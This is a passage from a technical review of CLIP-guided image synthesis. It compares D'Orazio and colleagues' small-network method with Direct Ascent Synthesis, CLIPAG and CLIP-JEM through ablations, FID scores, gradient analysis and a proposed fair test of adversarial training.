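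The method works as follows:

1. Search a collection of captioned web images, LAION Aesthetics, for the caption most similar to the prompt. Blur its image heavily.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the blurred image.
3. Rotate the prompt's embedding toward the region of CLIP's image embeddings, using the 256 most similar captions and their images.
4. Render the picture, make 32 copies with altered colors, size and slant, and average their CLIP embeddings.
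5. Adjust the small network's weights to bring this average closer to the rotated prompt embedding and, with less weight, to a blend of the embeddings of eight similar real images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the weights have had 400 updates.

The small network restricts the search because each of its weights affects many pixels at once. Unlike CLIPDraw's curves, it does not reduce the number of values to adjust. With five hidden layers of 256 units, it has about 265,000 weights, more than the 150,528 values of the picture.

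Its layers use sine functions, with lower frequencies in early layers and higher ones in deeper layers. A schedule gives the highest learning rate first to the early layers, then to deeper ones. The picture therefore gets its colors first, then shapes, then texture.

The method does contain a form of adversarial training, but it applies to the small network and not to CLIP. If w stands for the small network's weights and h_w for the picture it draws, step 2 solves

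min over w of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.01 ‖w‖ of L(h_{w+Δ}, blurred image) ]

This makes the starting picture less sensitive to small changes in the weights. It has no effect on how CLIP responds to pixels.

### Which parts of the method matter

D'Orazio and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 MS-COCO captions with parts of it removed. Removing the schedule had the largest effect. The FID rose sharply, and stripes appeared almost immediately and stayed. Removing the adversarial training of the small network made the search less restricted, which produced pictures that CLIP scored higher (similarity rose from 38.8 to 43.0) but that looked less like photographs (FID rose from 107.1 to 121.0).

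The test of the blending term is hard to interpret because the table lists the variant without it, which had an FID of 119.7, as also lacking the schedule. The test of the rotation has the same problem. The full method's FID of 107.1 also appears in a different table for a run of only 40 steps, with quite different values for the other two measures, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

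The full method uses real photographs that fit the prompt, so some of its success could come from them. A simpler variant, called Plain, tests this by starting from random weights and omitting the rotation and the blending term. Its FID on MS-COCO was 92.7, compared with 72.5 for the full method. The photographs and the rotation improve the result, but the method works without them.

D'Orazio and colleagues also started some searches from a picture that didn't match the prompt, such as a lake for "Some oranges are stacked up in a bowl". The resulting images still followed the prompt, and the starting picture mostly affected their colors and arrangement. Starting from a picture of a city with neon lights left more visible flaws.

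### Scores and baselines

The following scores come from D'Orazio and colleagues, who used 10,000 MS-COCO captions. CLIP similarity is again multiplied by 100.

| Method | FID | Inception Score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one model | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three models | 121.6 | 8.4 | 36.9 |
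| D'Orazio and colleagues, Plain | 92.7 | 9.5 | 46.9 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, full method | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

D'Orazio and colleagues say that their method halves the FID of Direct Ascent Synthesis and almost doubles its Inception Score. Both comparisons are with the one-model version of Direct Ascent Synthesis. Compared with the three-model version, which Fort and Whitaker's settings specify, their method's FID is 40% lower and its Inception Score is 14% higher.

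The MS-COCO result for one model may also understate what Direct Ascent Synthesis can do. Its CLIP similarity of 22.7 is close to what ordinary CLIP gives pure noise, which is odd for a method that directly raises this score. The same version reached 38.1 on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. Either something went wrong in the MS-COCO run or the two figures come from different scoring set-ups.

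The fairest comparison in the table is between Plain and Direct Ascent Synthesis with three models, since neither uses photographs related to the prompt. Plain's FID is 28.9 points better, though it uses only one CLIP model. On Flickr30k, Plain's FID is also better (119.2 against 161.1), but its Inception Score is worse (6.6 against 7.1), so the paper's statement that Plain beats Direct Ascent Synthesis on every measure is not quite right.

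Plain and the full method also take 400 steps instead of 100. On the same graphics card, however, the full method took 23 to 29 seconds per picture, while Direct Ascent Synthesis with three models took 45.

The paper lists CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM in the same table, using the scores Ganz and Elad published for 30,000 images. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets of images, so the comparison slightly disadvantages the new method. That is unlikely to explain why its FID is 30 points higher than CLIPAG's. CLIPAG's Inception Score of 18.7 is also about twice the new method's.

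The comparison with CLIP-JEM's ViT-B/32 version is more informative, because both methods began with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model. CLIP-JEM needed only 50 steps and no augmentation for its slightly better FID. D'Orazio and colleagues' method had ordinary CLIP process 32 copies at each of 400 steps, or 12,800 images in all, and also needed the small network and the retrieved photographs. CLIP-JEM's training seems to have replaced most of these aids, but it takes a lot of computation and is only worthwhile if one makes many pictures.

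One advantage of the small network is variety. When D'Orazio and colleagues used it to make several pictures for the same prompt, the pixel values varied about seven times as much as with Direct Ascent Synthesis, and the pictures matched the prompt about equally well. High variance doesn't necessarily mean useful variety, since changing the background color would also produce it.

### An aligned gradient and a constrained search

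All these methods follow CLIP's input gradient, but indirectly. Let B be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to whatever numbers the search adjusts, such as the components in Direct Ascent Synthesis or the weights of the small network. For a small step of plain gradient ascent, the picture changes by approximately

Δx ≈ α B Bᵀ ∇ₓs = α B Bᵀ Jᵀ (t̂ − s û) / ‖f(x)‖

J is again the matrix of derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training changes J, and therefore the input gradient, while a constrained search changes B but not J. When the search adjusts pixels directly, B has no effect, and the picture changes exactly along the input gradient.

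Either change can lead to a recognizable picture, so a picture alone does not show which one was responsible. Ganz and Elad displayed the gradients of ordinary CLIP for photographs and found them meaningless. Direct Ascent Synthesis does not contradict this finding, because it adds up thousands of gradients instead of showing a single raw one. These gradients come from 32 altered copies at each of 100 steps, and the method favors the broad patterns in each. The same caution applies to CLIPAG, because its best pictures also depend on averaging over altered copies.

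However, the results show that the gradients of ordinary CLIP are not pure noise. In Direct Ascent Synthesis and Plain, the restrictions on the search don't depend on the prompt, so they can favor smooth pictures but not a castle over a bowl of oranges. Only the term t̂ − s û contains the text, and it affects the picture through J. The gradient must therefore contain a consistent signal about what the named thing looks like, hidden under much stronger noise.

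This argument doesn't fully apply to D'Orazio and colleagues' complete method, because the prompt also determines which photographs the method retrieves, so Plain is the better evidence here.

As far as anyone has shown, a person can't see this signal in the gradients of ordinary CLIP, and adversarial training makes it more visible. If the goal is only to produce a picture, adversarial training may just change how much compute that takes and how good the picture looks. It matters much more to someone who wants to read a gradient as an explanation of what CLIP responds to, because a constrained search produces a new picture and leaves the gradient for a given photograph as unreadable as before.

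### What a fair test would hold fixed

Measuring how much adversarial training adds would require comparing an ordinary encoder with a robust copy of it. A third copy, fine-tuned on the same data without attacks, would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the extra training. All three should generate images using the same prompts, starting images, optimizer, and number of steps.

The test would then vary how the search represents the image, using plain pixels, components of many sizes or a small network, each with and without altered copies of the image. Changing one of these at a time would show what each contributes. People who don't know which prompt produced each picture could try to match pictures to prompts, so the test wouldn't need another CLIP model as the judge.

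No one seems to have run this test in full. The published comparisons each leave something out:

| Comparison | Robust encoder is a copy of the ordinary one | Same way of storing the picture | Same augmentation and steps | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, six prompts | Yes | Yes, pixels | Yes | No |
| CLIPAG in CLIPDraw | Probably not | Yes, curves | Yes | Yes |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, published scores | No | No | No | Yes |
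| D'Orazio and colleagues, with robust encoders | Not stated | Yes, small network | Not stated | No |

The last row refers to a test in which D'Orazio and colleagues ran their own method with the CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM encoders in place of ordinary CLIP. They show the results for ten prompts and conclude that the method works with these encoders too. They don't say whether the robust encoders gave better pictures. Scoring all three encoders on their 10,000 captions would have been a much fairer test.

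Croce and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they ran an ordinary encoder and its robust versions with identical settings. The robust encoders did clearly better even when altered copies of the image were used, which suggests that averaging over such copies can't fully replace adversarial training. But the comparison used only six prompts judged by eye, so it doesn't settle the question even for averaging. Whether components of many sizes or a small network could fully replace adversarial training is still unknown.

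Measuring the gradients directly would avoid the problem of the search. Srinivas and colleagues did this for classifiers, using a diffusion model as the reference, and they believe they were the first to make such a comparison quantitatively. For CLIP, the reference could be the difference between a text-to-image diffusion model's estimates with and without the prompt. If a robust encoder's gradient matched this reference better than an ordinary encoder's did on the same photographs, the improvement could not come from the search.
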